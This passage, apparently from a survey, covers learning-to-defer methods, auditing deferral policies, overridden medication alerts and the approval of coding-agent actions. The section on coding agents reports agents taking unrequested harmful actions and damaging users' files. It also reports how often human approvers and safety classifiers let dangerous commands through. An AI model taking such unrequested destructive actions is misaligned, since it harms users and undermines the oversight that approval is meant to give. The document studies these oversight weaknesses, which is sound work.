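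Gao and Yin choose the algorithm and router that do best in the worst case that Γ allows. Their toy example shows why this can favour the human. Half the patients have a trait that doctors can see but the log doesn't record. Patients with the trait gain 2 units of benefit only if treated, and the others gain 1 unit only if left untreated. Doctors treat 80% of the patients with the trait and 20% of the rest, which yields 1.2 units per patient on average, whereas treating everyone would yield 1.0. But the treated patients in the log gained 1.6 on average, because most of them had the trait, so an analysis that ignores confounding would favour replacing the doctors with an algorithm that treats everyone. With Γ = 4, that algorithm yields 1.0 in the worst case, so the router correctly keeps assigning patients to the doctors.

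They prove that if the worst-case estimate shows an improvement over a baseline policy, then with enough data the improvement is real, as long as the true confounding is no stronger than Γ. They also show that a human who uses hidden information well can remain worth consulting even when the algorithm is the best possible based on x.

Choosing Γ is difficult because the log doesn't contain the true probabilities. Gao and Yin discuss setting it from expert knowledge or from data, but either way requires some judgement. In one of their simulations, with three decision makers of differing insight, no method improved on the baseline when they assumed too little confounding. In simulations based on loan applications and a stroke trial, assuming too much reduced the gain but didn't remove it. All these tests used simulated human decisions that followed the sensitivity model, which favours a method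 built on it. Another test used real annotators' judgements of sentences, with confounding that the researchers created by deleting some of the outcomes. The method also did best in that test over a wide range of Γ.

Another group of methods defers when the data can't show which action is better. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) computes an interval for the effect of a treatment on each patient that accounts for both hidden confounding and scarce data. It recommends for or against treatment if the interval excludes zero and defers to an expert otherwise. On partly simulated data about infants, with one variable hidden, the error rate of the recommendations fell as more cases were deferred. *B-Learner* (2023) applies the same rule to intervals estimated differently. Like deferring when a classifier's confidence is low, the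 rule ignores how well the expert would do.

*A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no rule with a probability. Under the same sensitivity model, the method computes the tightest possible range for the average outcome of each of two actions. The target probability of deferring is the length of the overlap between the two ranges divided by the length of their combined range. In the paper's example, the ranges are 5 to 15 for action 0 and 8 to 18 for action 1. The overlap runs from 8 to 15 and the combined range from 5 to 18, so the probability of deferring is 7/13, or about 0.54. The midpoints, 10 and 13, give the actions probabilities of 0.39 and 0.61. A model then learns to predict all three numbers from x, and the policy takes the option with the largest. A model that matched this target exactly would choose action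 1 rather than defer, even though the overlap is more than half of the combined range.

In a simulation with known confounding, this method had lower regret than nearly all the other learned policies and was less sensitive to a wrong guess about how strong the confounding was. On the infant data, it deferred less than a third as often as an earlier method that learns from the loss of each choice, and had better outcomes.

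Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that their target omits the outcome of the individual case. The earlier method's training signal is noisy because it sets the cost of deferring at −12 if the expert's patient happens to score 17 and at −4 if the patient scores 9. But the average of those outcomes is the expert's track record on that kind of patient, and the optimal policy depends on it. The target would give two experts of very different skill the same deferral probability if the ranges for the two actions were the same. The paper's main theorem shows that successful training brings the learned policy close to the one the target defines, but not that this policy sends the right cases to the expert.

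## Estimating the optimal policy from both error rates

A clinic that still has its full record of answers and outcomes does not need deferral labels. It can estimate how often the radiologist and the classifier are each right on scans with features x, and defer where the radiologist is right more often. The two estimates can come from different scans, because Δ(x) is just the difference between the two accuracies.

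Moderate errors in these estimates do limited harm. If both estimated accuracies for some kind of scan are off by at most 0.02, the estimate of Δ is off by at most 0.04, so it can have the wrong sign only if the true Δ is within 0.04 of zero. Choosing the wrong reader then adds at most four errors per hundred scans of that kind. For any estimate Δ̂, the deferral loss of the policy based on it exceeds the optimum by at most E|Δ̂(X) − Δ(X)|.

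### Post-processing: estimate first, then decide

Charusaie and Samadi propose a method of this kind. They designed it for systems that must also satisfy a constraint, such as a limit on the number of deferrals or on the gap between demographic groups. It has four steps:

1. Write the goal and the constraint as lists of numbers for each x, with one entry for each answer the machine could give and a last entry for deferring. For accuracy on a yes-or-no question, the list is Pr(Y = 0 | x), Pr(Y = 1 | x), Pr(Y = M | x). For a limit on deferrals it is 0, 0, 1, because only deferring uses the human's time.
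2. Estimate the unknown probabilities, or scores, on training data with any ordinary classification or regression method.
3. Subtract k times the constraint's list from the goal's list, and take the option with the largest entry.
4. Tune k on separate validation data, using the smallest value that satisfies the constraint there.

With several constraints, each has its own multiplier, and the algorithm searches over combinations of them. (The printed pseudocode omits the multipliers from that line, but the theorem behind it includes them.)

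Without a limit on deferrals, k is zero and the rule defers when the human is more likely to be right than the machine's best answer. With a limit, k is the threshold that Δ must exceed, so the condition becomes Δ > k. Suppose the radiologist can read only 30% of all scans in the clinic where half the films are standard (Δ = 0.07) and half are bedside (Δ = −0.10). Any threshold below 0.07 sends all the standard films to the radiologist, which exceeds the limit, and any threshold above it sends none. The method sets k = 0.07 and defers each standard film with probability 0.6. The error rate is 20% − 0.3 × 7% = 17.9%.

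Charusaie and Samadi extend the Neyman–Pearson lemma to prove that policies of this form are optimal. Neyman and Pearson showed in 1933 that the best statistical test with a limited rate of false alarms compares a likelihood ratio with a threshold.

A fairness constraint can require more information than the two accuracies. Demographic parity, for example, requires similar shares of positive answers in two groups, so the method also needs Pr(M = 1 | x), the chance that the human says yes, rightly or wrongly. A deferral policy can also be unfair even when the classifier and the human are each fair on their own. In an example from Charusaie and Samadi, there are four equally common kinds of case, two in each of two groups, and the correct answer is always yes. In the first group, the classifier is right on one kind and the human on the other. In the second group, both are right on the same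 kind and wrong on the other. The classifier and the human are therefore each right half the time in both groups, but the optimal deferral policy is right every time in the first group and only half the time in the second.

The method guarantees that, on new cases, the policy exceeds the constraint by at most the error in the estimated scores plus a term that shrinks roughly like √(log n / n), where n is the number of validation cases. The theorem takes the quality of those scores as given, so the guarantee is of little use to a clinic with a poor model of its radiologist.

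Charusaie and Samadi tested the method on three datasets, including COMPAS, which contains records of 7,214 criminal defendants. The task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. For 1,000 of the defendants, the data include predictions by people who had read a description of the case. Over ten runs, the method achieved smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants than adapted versions of the methods of Madras and colleagues and of Mozannar and Sontag. The method was not necessarily more accurate when the gap didn't matter.

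The Hatespeech dataset has 24,802 tweets, each labeled by at least three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or neither. A separate model predicted which tweets used African-American dialect. The researchers limited the gap between dialects to 0.1 for hate speech and 0.01 for offensive tweets. The system met both limits on new tweets but lost some accuracy. Under the stricter limit, its answers followed much the same pattern as the crowd workers'.

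ACSIncome, a dataset of 1.6 million rows of American survey data on income, has no human predictions, so the researchers simulated a person who is right 85% of the time about white people and 60% of the time about everyone else. The constraint limited differences between the groups in the rates of correct positive and correct negative answers. The system met this constraint, and its accuracy stayed close to 87%, rising slightly as the limit loosened.

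None of these experiments tests Proposition 5.4, the result that identical deferral labels can require opposite policies. The competing methods also learn from the true answers and the human's answers, and none of the experiments trains a policy on deferral labels alone. The proposition is a theorem, but the experiments don't show how often deferral labels alone would lead to the wrong policy in practice.

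### Weighted labels and surrogate losses

One objection to Proposition 5.4 is that it rarely applies in practice. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes the standard training data for learning to defer as inputs, true answers and expert predictions. These data are enough to estimate the optimal policy.

The objection is largely right. Charusaie and Samadi call their result a drawback of in-processing methods, which handle constraints during training instead of afterwards. This claim is too broad, because an in-processing method has the problem only if it discards the losses, and it can keep them by weighting the labels.

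Let D again be the machine's loss minus the human's on a past case. Label the case "defer" if D is positive and "do not defer" otherwise, and give it the weight |D|. The expected weight of the cases on which a policy r disagrees with the label is

E[ |D| · 1{r(X) ≠ label} ] = E[ max(D, 0) ] − E[ r(X)·D ]

= E[ max(D, 0) ] − E[ r(X)·E[D | X] ].

The policy doesn't affect the first term, so the best policy defers wherever E[D | X] is positive. Under 0–1 loss, this means deferring wherever Δ(x) > 0.

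A tie has D = 0 and gets no weight, so the tie rule no longer affects the learned policy. In the first of the two clinics with 900 scans, 600 ties drop out and leave 300 "defer" labels, so a learner defers every scan. In the second, 600 "do not defer" labels outweigh 300 "defer" labels, so it defers none. Each policy is optimal for its clinic. Weighting also accounts for the size of losses, because one large loss can outweigh several small gains.

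If each consultation costs c, D − c replaces D in the calculation. A tie then counts as "do not defer" with weight c, because the clinic would pay for a second reader without getting a better answer. A clinic that has deleted its ties can still learn the sign of Δ from the remaining labels but can't tell whether Δ is larger than c.

Many systems use a surrogate loss instead. The deferral loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever a decision changes, so researchers replace it with a smooth function. The surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, also produces the optimal policy. A common version, due to Mozannar and Sontag, treats "defer" as one more possible answer and gives every option a probability. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, use a form that amounts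 to

−log p(true answer) − 1{expert right} · log p(defer).

The first term raises the probability of the true answer on every training case. The second raises the probability of "defer" whenever the expert was right, even if the machine was right too. Both "defer" and the machine's answer therefore become more probable when the expert and the machine are both right, and neither is raised when both are wrong, so the comparison depends on how often only one of the two was right. With enough data, an expert accuracy of 0.80 and a machine accuracy of 0.75 give probabilities of 0.80/1.80 = 0.44 for "defer" and 0.75/1.80 = 0.42 for the machine's answer, so the system defers.

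*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that replaces the yes-or-no factor with 1 − c, where c is the expert's loss on that case plus any fee. The new factor reflects the size of the expert's loss as well as whether the expert was right.

Proposition 5.4 therefore leaves most of these methods untouched. It still applies to a system that fits its final policy to unweighted labels.

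Consistent training can have practical drawbacks. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that training the classifier and the policy together tends to make the classifier less accurate on the cases likely to be deferred. If the experts are unavailable, the system has to answer the cases it handles worst.

### Density-ratio deferral

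In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) developed another method for a classifier that is already in place. For each reader, machine or expert, they define an ideal distribution by reweighting the cases to favour those on which the reader has a low loss. A penalty, whose strength depends on a parameter γ, keeps this distribution close to the true one. The policy defers a case when the ratio of its density in the machine's ideal distribution to its density in the expert's is low enough.

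The system can learn when to defer without constructing either distribution. Every past case enters the training data twice, once as a "machine" copy with weight exp(−machine's loss/γ) and once as an "expert" copy with weight exp(−expert's loss/γ). A model then learns to tell the two kinds of copy apart using only x, so the system can decide whether to defer a new case without first consulting the expert.

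With 0–1 loss and γ = 0.5, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong one about 0.135. For the clinic's standard films, the average weight is 0.974 for the radiologist and 0.914 for the classifier, so the "expert" copies have more weight and the system defers. For bedside films, the weights are 0.654 and 0.741, so the system leaves them to the classifier. When both readers are right or both are wrong, the two copies get the same weight, so the case favours neither reader.

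Because the method compares ratios, it can rank cases differently from Δ, which matters when the expert's time is limited. Suppose the expert is right 30% of the time and the machine 20% on one kind of case, and 95% and 80% on another. The ratios of machine weight to expert weight are about 0.78 and 0.86, so the method defers the first kind first, even though deferring the second kind would prevent 15 errors per hundred cases instead of 10. Soen and colleagues prove that, under 0–1 loss, suitable unequal values of γ for the two readers lead to the optimal policy for any one consultation cost, but changing γ requires retraining.

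They compared the method with several others on photographs and medical images, using larger neural networks as the experts. They also damaged the data, for example by mislabelling some classes or giving the expert few examples outside its speciality. On clean data, the methods performed about equally well. On damaged data, the density-ratio method usually came first or second and beat deferral based on the machine's confidence.

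The density-ratio method's closest competitor was a simpler regression. It scores each past case 1 if only one of the readers was right, −1 if only the other was, and 0 for a tie, then predicts the score from x, which estimates Δ directly, up to sign. The regression beat the density-ratio method in two of the damaged settings and failed badly in a third, perhaps because it overfitted. The comparison included no human judgements, so it doesn't show which method handles human error better.

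### How many judgements the estimates need

Suppose that for one kind of scan p10 = 0.15 and p01 = 0.10, so Δ = 0.05. The clinic wants a standard error of 0.025, half of Δ. If both readers judge the same scans, the variance per scan is p10 + p01 − Δ² = 0.2475, the same as with three labels. The clinic therefore needs 0.2475/0.025² = 396 scans.

If the readers judge separate samples instead, their variances add. With accuracies of 0.80 and 0.75, the total is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.3475, so each reader needs 556 scans. Pairing helps here because the readers tend to fail on the same scans, and those failures cancel in the difference. Pairing would make no difference if their mistakes were unrelated, and would be worse than separate samples if they tended to fail on different scans.

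The radiologist's time is usually the scarce resource. If the clinic knows the true answers for thousands of other scans of this kind, it can run the classifier on all of them and learn its accuracy almost exactly. Only the radiologist's accuracy then remains uncertain, and 0.16/0.025² = 256 readings are enough. The number falls to about 235 if the clinic adjusts for how well the classifier did on the scans the radiologist happened to read.

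With a standard error of half of Δ, the clinic would get a statistically significant result only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780 paired scans.

The clinic does not have to wait for a statistically significant difference to choose a policy, though. If it picks whichever reader did better on 100 paired scans, it will be right about 84% of the time, and the wrong choices will add an average of 0.8 errors per hundred future scans. With 396 paired scans, that average falls to about 0.1.

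These figures are for a single kind of scan. Ten kinds that share no information need ten times as many judgements, and halving Δ roughly quadruples the number needed. For raw images, where no two cases have identical features, a model has to estimate each reader's accuracy from similar images. The number of judgements needed then depends on how smoothly accuracy varies from one image to the next, which a simple formula can't provide.

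### Training with few human judgements

Many organisations have only one human answer per case, from whoever was on duty. Alves and colleagues train a single model on such data to predict, from a case's features and an expert's identity, whether that expert would be right. A separate classifier estimates the probability that each possible answer is correct. The system compares the classifier's chance of being right with each expert's, and if workloads are limited, an optimisation program assigns the whole batch of cases at once. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, the system cut the cost of misclassification by an average of 8.4%.

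Alves and colleagues show that their estimates lead to the optimal policy as the data grow, as long as workloads are unlimited and there is no hidden confounding. Hidden confounding would arise if, for example, a supervisor gave the best analyst the trickiest cases for reasons that the features don't capture. The estimates rely on the assumption that cases did not reach the experts in this way, in place of the missing answers.

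Ramgolam and colleagues use far fewer expert answers, only 20 per expert in one setting, but they have the true answer for every training image. Their model summarises an expert's answers as a list of numbers, then uses this summary and a new image to predict whether the expert would be right. They also train the model on images the expert never saw. When its prediction for an image has a confidence of at least 0.95, they train it to make the same prediction on heavily distorted copies of that image.

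The trained model then generates a complete set of answers for each expert. If it predicts that the expert would be right on an image, it fills in the true answer. Otherwise, it picks a wrong answer at random. The deferral system trains on these answers as if the experts had given them.

The experts in the tests were simulated too. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, each expert was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two. With 100 answers per expert, the two best versions of the system were 88.8% and 89.1% accurate, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone. On traffic signs, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 92.9% with 86 answers per expert. The researchers chose a weak classifier because a modern one would have left little for the experts to do.

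A further test used experts who knew only two of the ten classes. All four versions of the system did worse than the classifier alone, by 0.9 to 12.3 percentage points. An optimal policy can't do worse than never deferring, so these losses come from training and estimation.

The method makes up for missing answers by assuming that an expert who is right on one image will be right on similar ones. The simulated experts satisfy this assumption by construction because their accuracy depends only on the class. A tired radiologist may not be so consistent, and Ramgolam and colleagues warn that even a little inconsistency in the few initial answers can do disproportionate damage. They contrast their method with Nguyen, Do and Carneiro's 2025 method for missing annotations, which tolerates noisy answers but needs more of them.

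### Choosing which judgements to buy

A clinic that pays for each reading can also choose which readings to buy. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) adapts active learning, in which a learner requests only the labels it expects to be useful. For each training case, its method decides which expert to ask and with what probability, and asks at most one. In experiments on several datasets, this was about as accurate as training with every expert's answers. As with randomised routing, the known probabilities let the learner correct for the cases it asked about less often. An earlier method by Reid and colleagues assumes that a generalised linear model describes the expert's performance, which the paper criticises as too restrictive in many applications.

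Other methods learn while the system is in use. In the setting that Dang and colleagues study, the system either answers a case itself or picks one of the available experts, and then learns only whether that choice was right. To keep learning about the alternatives, it sometimes picks an action at random. In the general version of the method, the chance of a random action at round t is t^(−1/3) after the first few rounds, so it is 10% at round 1,000 and 1% at round 1,000,000. This gives about 15,000 random actions over a million rounds.

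They prove that the average loss per case approaches that of the best fixed linear scoring rule. The proof assumes, roughly, that one such rule can do as well as a rule chosen separately for each case. In a test on 100,000 news articles, three simulated experts each began with perfect knowledge of two of four topics and guessed on the others. Their knowledge and availability changed over time. The system kept sending articles to experts who were good at them, and its accuracy rose.

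A hospital would probably reject the random actions because they include answers as well as referrals, so the system would sometimes give a patient a randomly chosen diagnosis. Randomising only between two competent readers avoids this.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies a harder case. The system learns whether the machine was right only if it defers, and only after the expert has worked through a queue. The machine is a language model that answers each question 20 times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree. The system has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence.

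Using the observed accuracy directly can make the system stop deferring too early and never correct the mistake. If the model was right on the first two deferred questions at some confidence level, its estimated accuracy is 100%. The system then stops deferring such questions and gets no more feedback on them, even if the true accuracy is, say, 70%. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower bound on accuracy. In their experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error and 0.25 for a consultation, so without a queue the system should stop deferring once the model's accuracy exceeds 75%. Over 100,000 questions, their formula would require 49 correct answers in a row at a given confidence level before the lower bound exceeded 75%.

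The experiments used two small Qwen models on school mathematics, harder mathematics and medical exam questions. On the medical questions, the models' confidence was nearly useless. When all 20 of a model's answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for the other. A system that treated agreement as a measure of accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much regret as the better version of the cautious method.

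Saketos and colleagues avoid needing data on the experts' mistakes by assuming that the experts are always right. The human advantage then equals the machine's error rate, and the policy becomes a confidence rule that uses learned accuracies and accounts for the queue. If the experts make mistakes, the system overestimates their accuracy and misestimates the machine's, because it treats the experts' answers as correct.

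Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, question whether the system should use the expert's answer unchanged. If a weather forecaster's predictions are always two degrees too high, their error is large, but subtracting two degrees makes them accurate. The method learns a correction for each expert while it learns which answers are worth requesting. These tasks interfere with each other because an expert can look worthless until the correction is good enough.

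The researchers tested the method on one synthetic and three temperature series, with simulated sensors or trained models as experts. Its average cost, squared error plus fees, was lower than that of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. On the Jena data, it was 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best of the seven. At the standard fee, the method bought an answer on every scored round in Jena and Delhi, so its advantage on those series can't have come from choosing when not to buy. Raising the fee on the Jena data to 50 times the standard one reduced the share of rounds with a purchase from 96% to 0.1%.

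This method needs the true outcome on every round, whether or not it requests an answer. Its guarantee also assumes that the risk of each option is a linear function of known features. Weather forecasting meets the first condition because the temperature can be observed the next day, regardless of who predicted it. But a clinic that sends a patient home without treatment may never learn whether the scan showed pneumonia.

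## Auditing a deferral policy

Audits often start from a complaint. A radiologist says that the software sends over too many scans, or patients say that it serves some of them worse than others. Each complaint is a claim about the deferral policy, and the records needed to check it depend on what it claims.

| Claim | Records that could support or refute it |
|---|---|
| The radiologist reads more scans than agreed | Logged decisions |
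| The software departs from its stated rule | Logged decisions, features and the rule version |
| The system defers too often | Both readers' answers and the truth on deferred scans |
| The system defers too rarely | Both readers' answers and the truth on a random sample of kept scans |
| The system defers the wrong scans | Both readers' answers and the truth on deferred and kept scans, by kind of scan |
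| The system makes more errors for one group | The system's answers and the truth, by group |
| The routing is worse for one group | Both readers' answers and the truth on deferred and kept scans, by group |
| The system is worse than the doctors it replaced | The doctors' answers on a random sample of kept scans, and the truth on all scans |

A deferral frequency is enough to settle only the first claim. If the radiologist should read 20% of the scans, a system that defers 20% may still defer some that the AI should handle and keep some that the radiologist should read.

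The last claim is easy to confuse with a comparison against the classifier alone. Palomba and colleagues discuss a hospital where doctors used to diagnose every patient and a model now diagnoses some of them. Keeping the model's answers on deferred cases doesn't help there, because the hospital lacks the doctors' diagnoses for the patients the model handled. Without those diagnoses, it can compare the doctors with the model only for cases near the routing threshold.

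### Equal deferral rates for two groups

An auditor who has only frequencies may be tempted to compare them across groups. In this invented log, the deferral rate is the same for men and women, and so is the error rate:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Scans deferred | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Deferred scans the radiologist got right | 180 | 180 |
| Kept scans the classifier got right | 760 | 760 |
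| Deferred scans the classifier would have got right | 120 | 190 |
| Kept scans the radiologist would have got right | 720 | 780 |
| Errors under the policy | 60 | 60 |
| Errors if every routing were reversed | 160 | 30 |

An ordinary log with outcomes contains only the first three rows, which are the same for men and women. Reversing the routing would raise the men's errors to 160 but halve the women's. The women therefore have a valid complaint, even though the system is 94% accurate for both groups.

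Unequal deferral rates can also be optimal. Suppose 60% of the men's films and 30% of the women's are bedside films, which the classifier reads better. The optimal policy then defers 40% of the men's films and 70% of the women's. Cutting the women's rate to 40% to match the men's would add about two errors per hundred women.

A gap in accuracy between groups doesn't prove the routing is at fault either. In the four-case example from Charusaie and Samadi, both readers fail on the same cases in one group, so no policy can get that group above 50%, and any system above 50% accuracy overall treats the groups unequally. The remedy there is a better reader for that group. But an auditor shouldn't assume a gap is harmless. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) warns that deferral systems designed without regard to fairness may worsen existing biases, and cites work by Jones and colleagues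 that found this for models that may decline to answer.

### Overridden medication alerts

Hospitals have long collected a related statistic, the rate at which doctors override alerts from prescribing software. The software shows an alert when an order looks dangerous, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the alert. Because the doctor makes the final decision on every alert, the override rate measures disagreement with the software rather than how cases are routed. The data are still useful because researchers have often gone back to the patients' charts and judged whether the overrides were right.

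*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 such studies. One of them, by Nanji and colleagues, covered several types of alert. The last column below is the product of that study's percentages.

| Alert type | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 62 |
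| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 686 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 530 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 51 |

The reviewers found that doctors were usually right to dismiss the allergy alerts and usually wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts. An auditor who saw only the override rates would have treated the two kinds of alert as the same problem.

A high override rate isn't reliably a bad sign, even for one type of alert. In an intensive-care study in the same review, doctors overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and the reviewer judged 87.5% of those overrides appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts, and only 85 of the 289 overrides reviewed were appropriate.

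The reviewers' verdicts also depend on which overrides they look at and what they count as appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts, of which doctors overrode 60%, almost exactly the rate in the table. Its reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, against 12% in the table. They reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so their figure doesn't apply to prescribers in general. More than a fifth of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

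Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, also reviewed alerts logged as accepted. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse examined 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, all for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. The log listed 200 overrides and 182 acceptances. But many doctors had cancelled the order and then placed it again, and the researchers counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override. This raised the number of overrides to 355, so they reclassified at least 155 of the 182 logged acceptances as overrides.

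The reviewers judged only 28 of the 382 alerts clinically relevant:

| | Doctor's response appropriate | Inappropriate | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert irrelevant | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The doctors overrode 93% of the alerts, but most of the alerts were irrelevant and ignoring them was correct. They responded appropriately to 92% of all alerts, but to less than half of the 28 that mattered. An auditor needs the whole table, because the override rate makes the doctors look careless and the 92% figure doesn't show how often they mishandled the alerts that mattered.

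Override rates sometimes barely change with the severity of the risk. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts at one American hospital in 2023. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Administration records were a better guide than the override rate to whether alerts were false. In 52% of all the alerts, the patient had already received the same drug after the allergy went on file, so many alerts were probably false. Masud and colleagues also consider whether doctors dismiss alerts out of habit. Nobody reviewed the individual decisions, so we can't tell from the study how much of the override rate each explanation accounts for.

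The software's settings matter too. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. The hospital assigned different problems to different levels, so alert design isn't the only cause of these differences. Pooling the three levels gives a rate of 33%, which would change whenever a pharmacist moved a problem from one level to another.

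### Approving the actions of AI agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. When it asks permission to run a command, it defers that decision to the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans.

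A 97% approval rate is consistent with very different users. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A careful user who rejects exactly those 30 approves 97% of commands, and so does an inattentive user who rejects 30 at random and catches, on average, about one dangerous command.

Anthropic tested which description was closer to the truth by hiring 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", which approves or blocks actions without asking the user. Its published totals are enough to reconstruct all four possible events:

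| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. If blocking is treated as the correct decision, the human advantage is (6 − 800)/1,053, or −0.75, which sampling error can't plausibly explain. Records like this identify Δ, whereas the approval rate did not reveal the human disadvantage.

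The result holds only for dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053, so a full comparison also requires counting how many safe commands each reader blocks. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if they had been. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands.

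Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and users who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Other agent data record how often users made each decision, but not whether the individual decisions were right. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping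 in. The Decoder, a news site, reads the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rates aren't enough to determine which reading is right, because nobody checked whether the interruptions came when they were needed.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Good deferral would produce this pattern, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

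A logged approval may not record a judgement. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions this way more often than the others, so knowing about the risks did not ensure close review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. The collection has no count of sessions that went well, so it shows some of the ways approval fails but not how often.

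### Choosing the baseline

An auditor who has both readers' answers must still decide what to compare the policy with. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) found in *False Floors* that this choice can reverse the audit's conclusion. They studied safety routers, which send each request to one of several language models, with no human involved. "Deferral" here means sending a request to a different model instead of the single model that would otherwise answer every request. The value of the deferrals is the single model's rate of harmful answers on the deferred requests, minus the rate for the models that answered them instead.

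In their main test, they used 393 harmful requests and graded answers from 44 models. They held out whole categories of requests in turn, so that the router faced kinds of request it had not trained on. There were two ways to choose the single model for comparison:

- Chosen on the training data, as an operator would have to do, it made the deferrals worth +0.0770, or 7.7 fewer harmful answers per hundred deferred requests.
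- Chosen with hindsight, as the model that did best on the test requests themselves, it made them worth −0.1023.

In every round of the test, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers, so the hindsight choice always scored zero and no router could have beaten it. Over the whole test, the router's rate of harmful answers was 8.2%, compared with 11.3% for the model chosen in advance.

The positive figure is weak evidence of the router's skill. It comes from 146 requests in two of the five rounds, because in the other three the router used the same model as the baseline. In those two rounds it sent every request to one other model, so it had picked a better model overall but had not distinguished between requests. When the test requests came from familiar categories, choosing the single model in hindsight gave it a much smaller advantage, and the router beat even that choice on average.

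Bhatti and Vaddina also ran a router with no information about individual requests, by shuffling each model's predicted harm across the requests. Measured against a hindsight baseline, with the router following its predictions fully, the real router's deferrals had an apparent value of −0.0866. The shuffled router's deferrals had an apparent value of −0.0202, about a quarter of that loss. Sending requests away from the best model tends to do harm even when the requests are chosen arbitrarily. Bhatti and Vaddina caution against concluding that this effect accounts for exactly a quarter of the loss.

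An auditor should fix the baseline for a deferral policy before anyone looks at the results. Suppose two readers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. On a sample of 100 scans, whichever reader does better will score about 82% on average, so choosing that reader as the baseline afterwards inflates it by about two percentage points through chance. It also helps to compare the policy with one that defers the same share of scans at random. If the radiologist is better than the classifier on every kind of scan, random deferral also beats the classifier alone, so a gain over the classifier doesn't show that the policy is good at choosing which scans to defer.

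### What to record

These are the fields an auditor would want for each scan, besides its features and the decision:

| Field | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Routing score and threshold | Finding close calls and comparing the readers near the threshold |
| Probability of going to the human | Weighting cases when some routings are random |
| Version of the rule and classifier | Keeping decisions made under different policies apart |
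| Machine's answer, including on deferred scans | Finding needless deferrals |
| Human's answer and the reader's identity | Measuring the accuracy of each reader |
| Whether the human saw the machine's answer first | Telling independent judgements from copied ones |
| Number of cases the human had already read that day | Detecting fatigue |
| Outcome, with its date and source | Deciding who was right |
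| Membership of a random sample read by both | Finding missed deferrals |

Showing the human the AI's answer first can change the result of the audit. On bedside films, a radiologist who sees the classifier's answer and always copies it will score 70% instead of 60%, and the human advantage calculated from the log will be zero instead of −0.10. For the random sample, the radiologist should therefore answer before seeing the classifier's answer. The sample also has to include enough cases from each group in the complaint, which can mean several hundred paired readings per group when the radiologist and classifier are about equally accurate.

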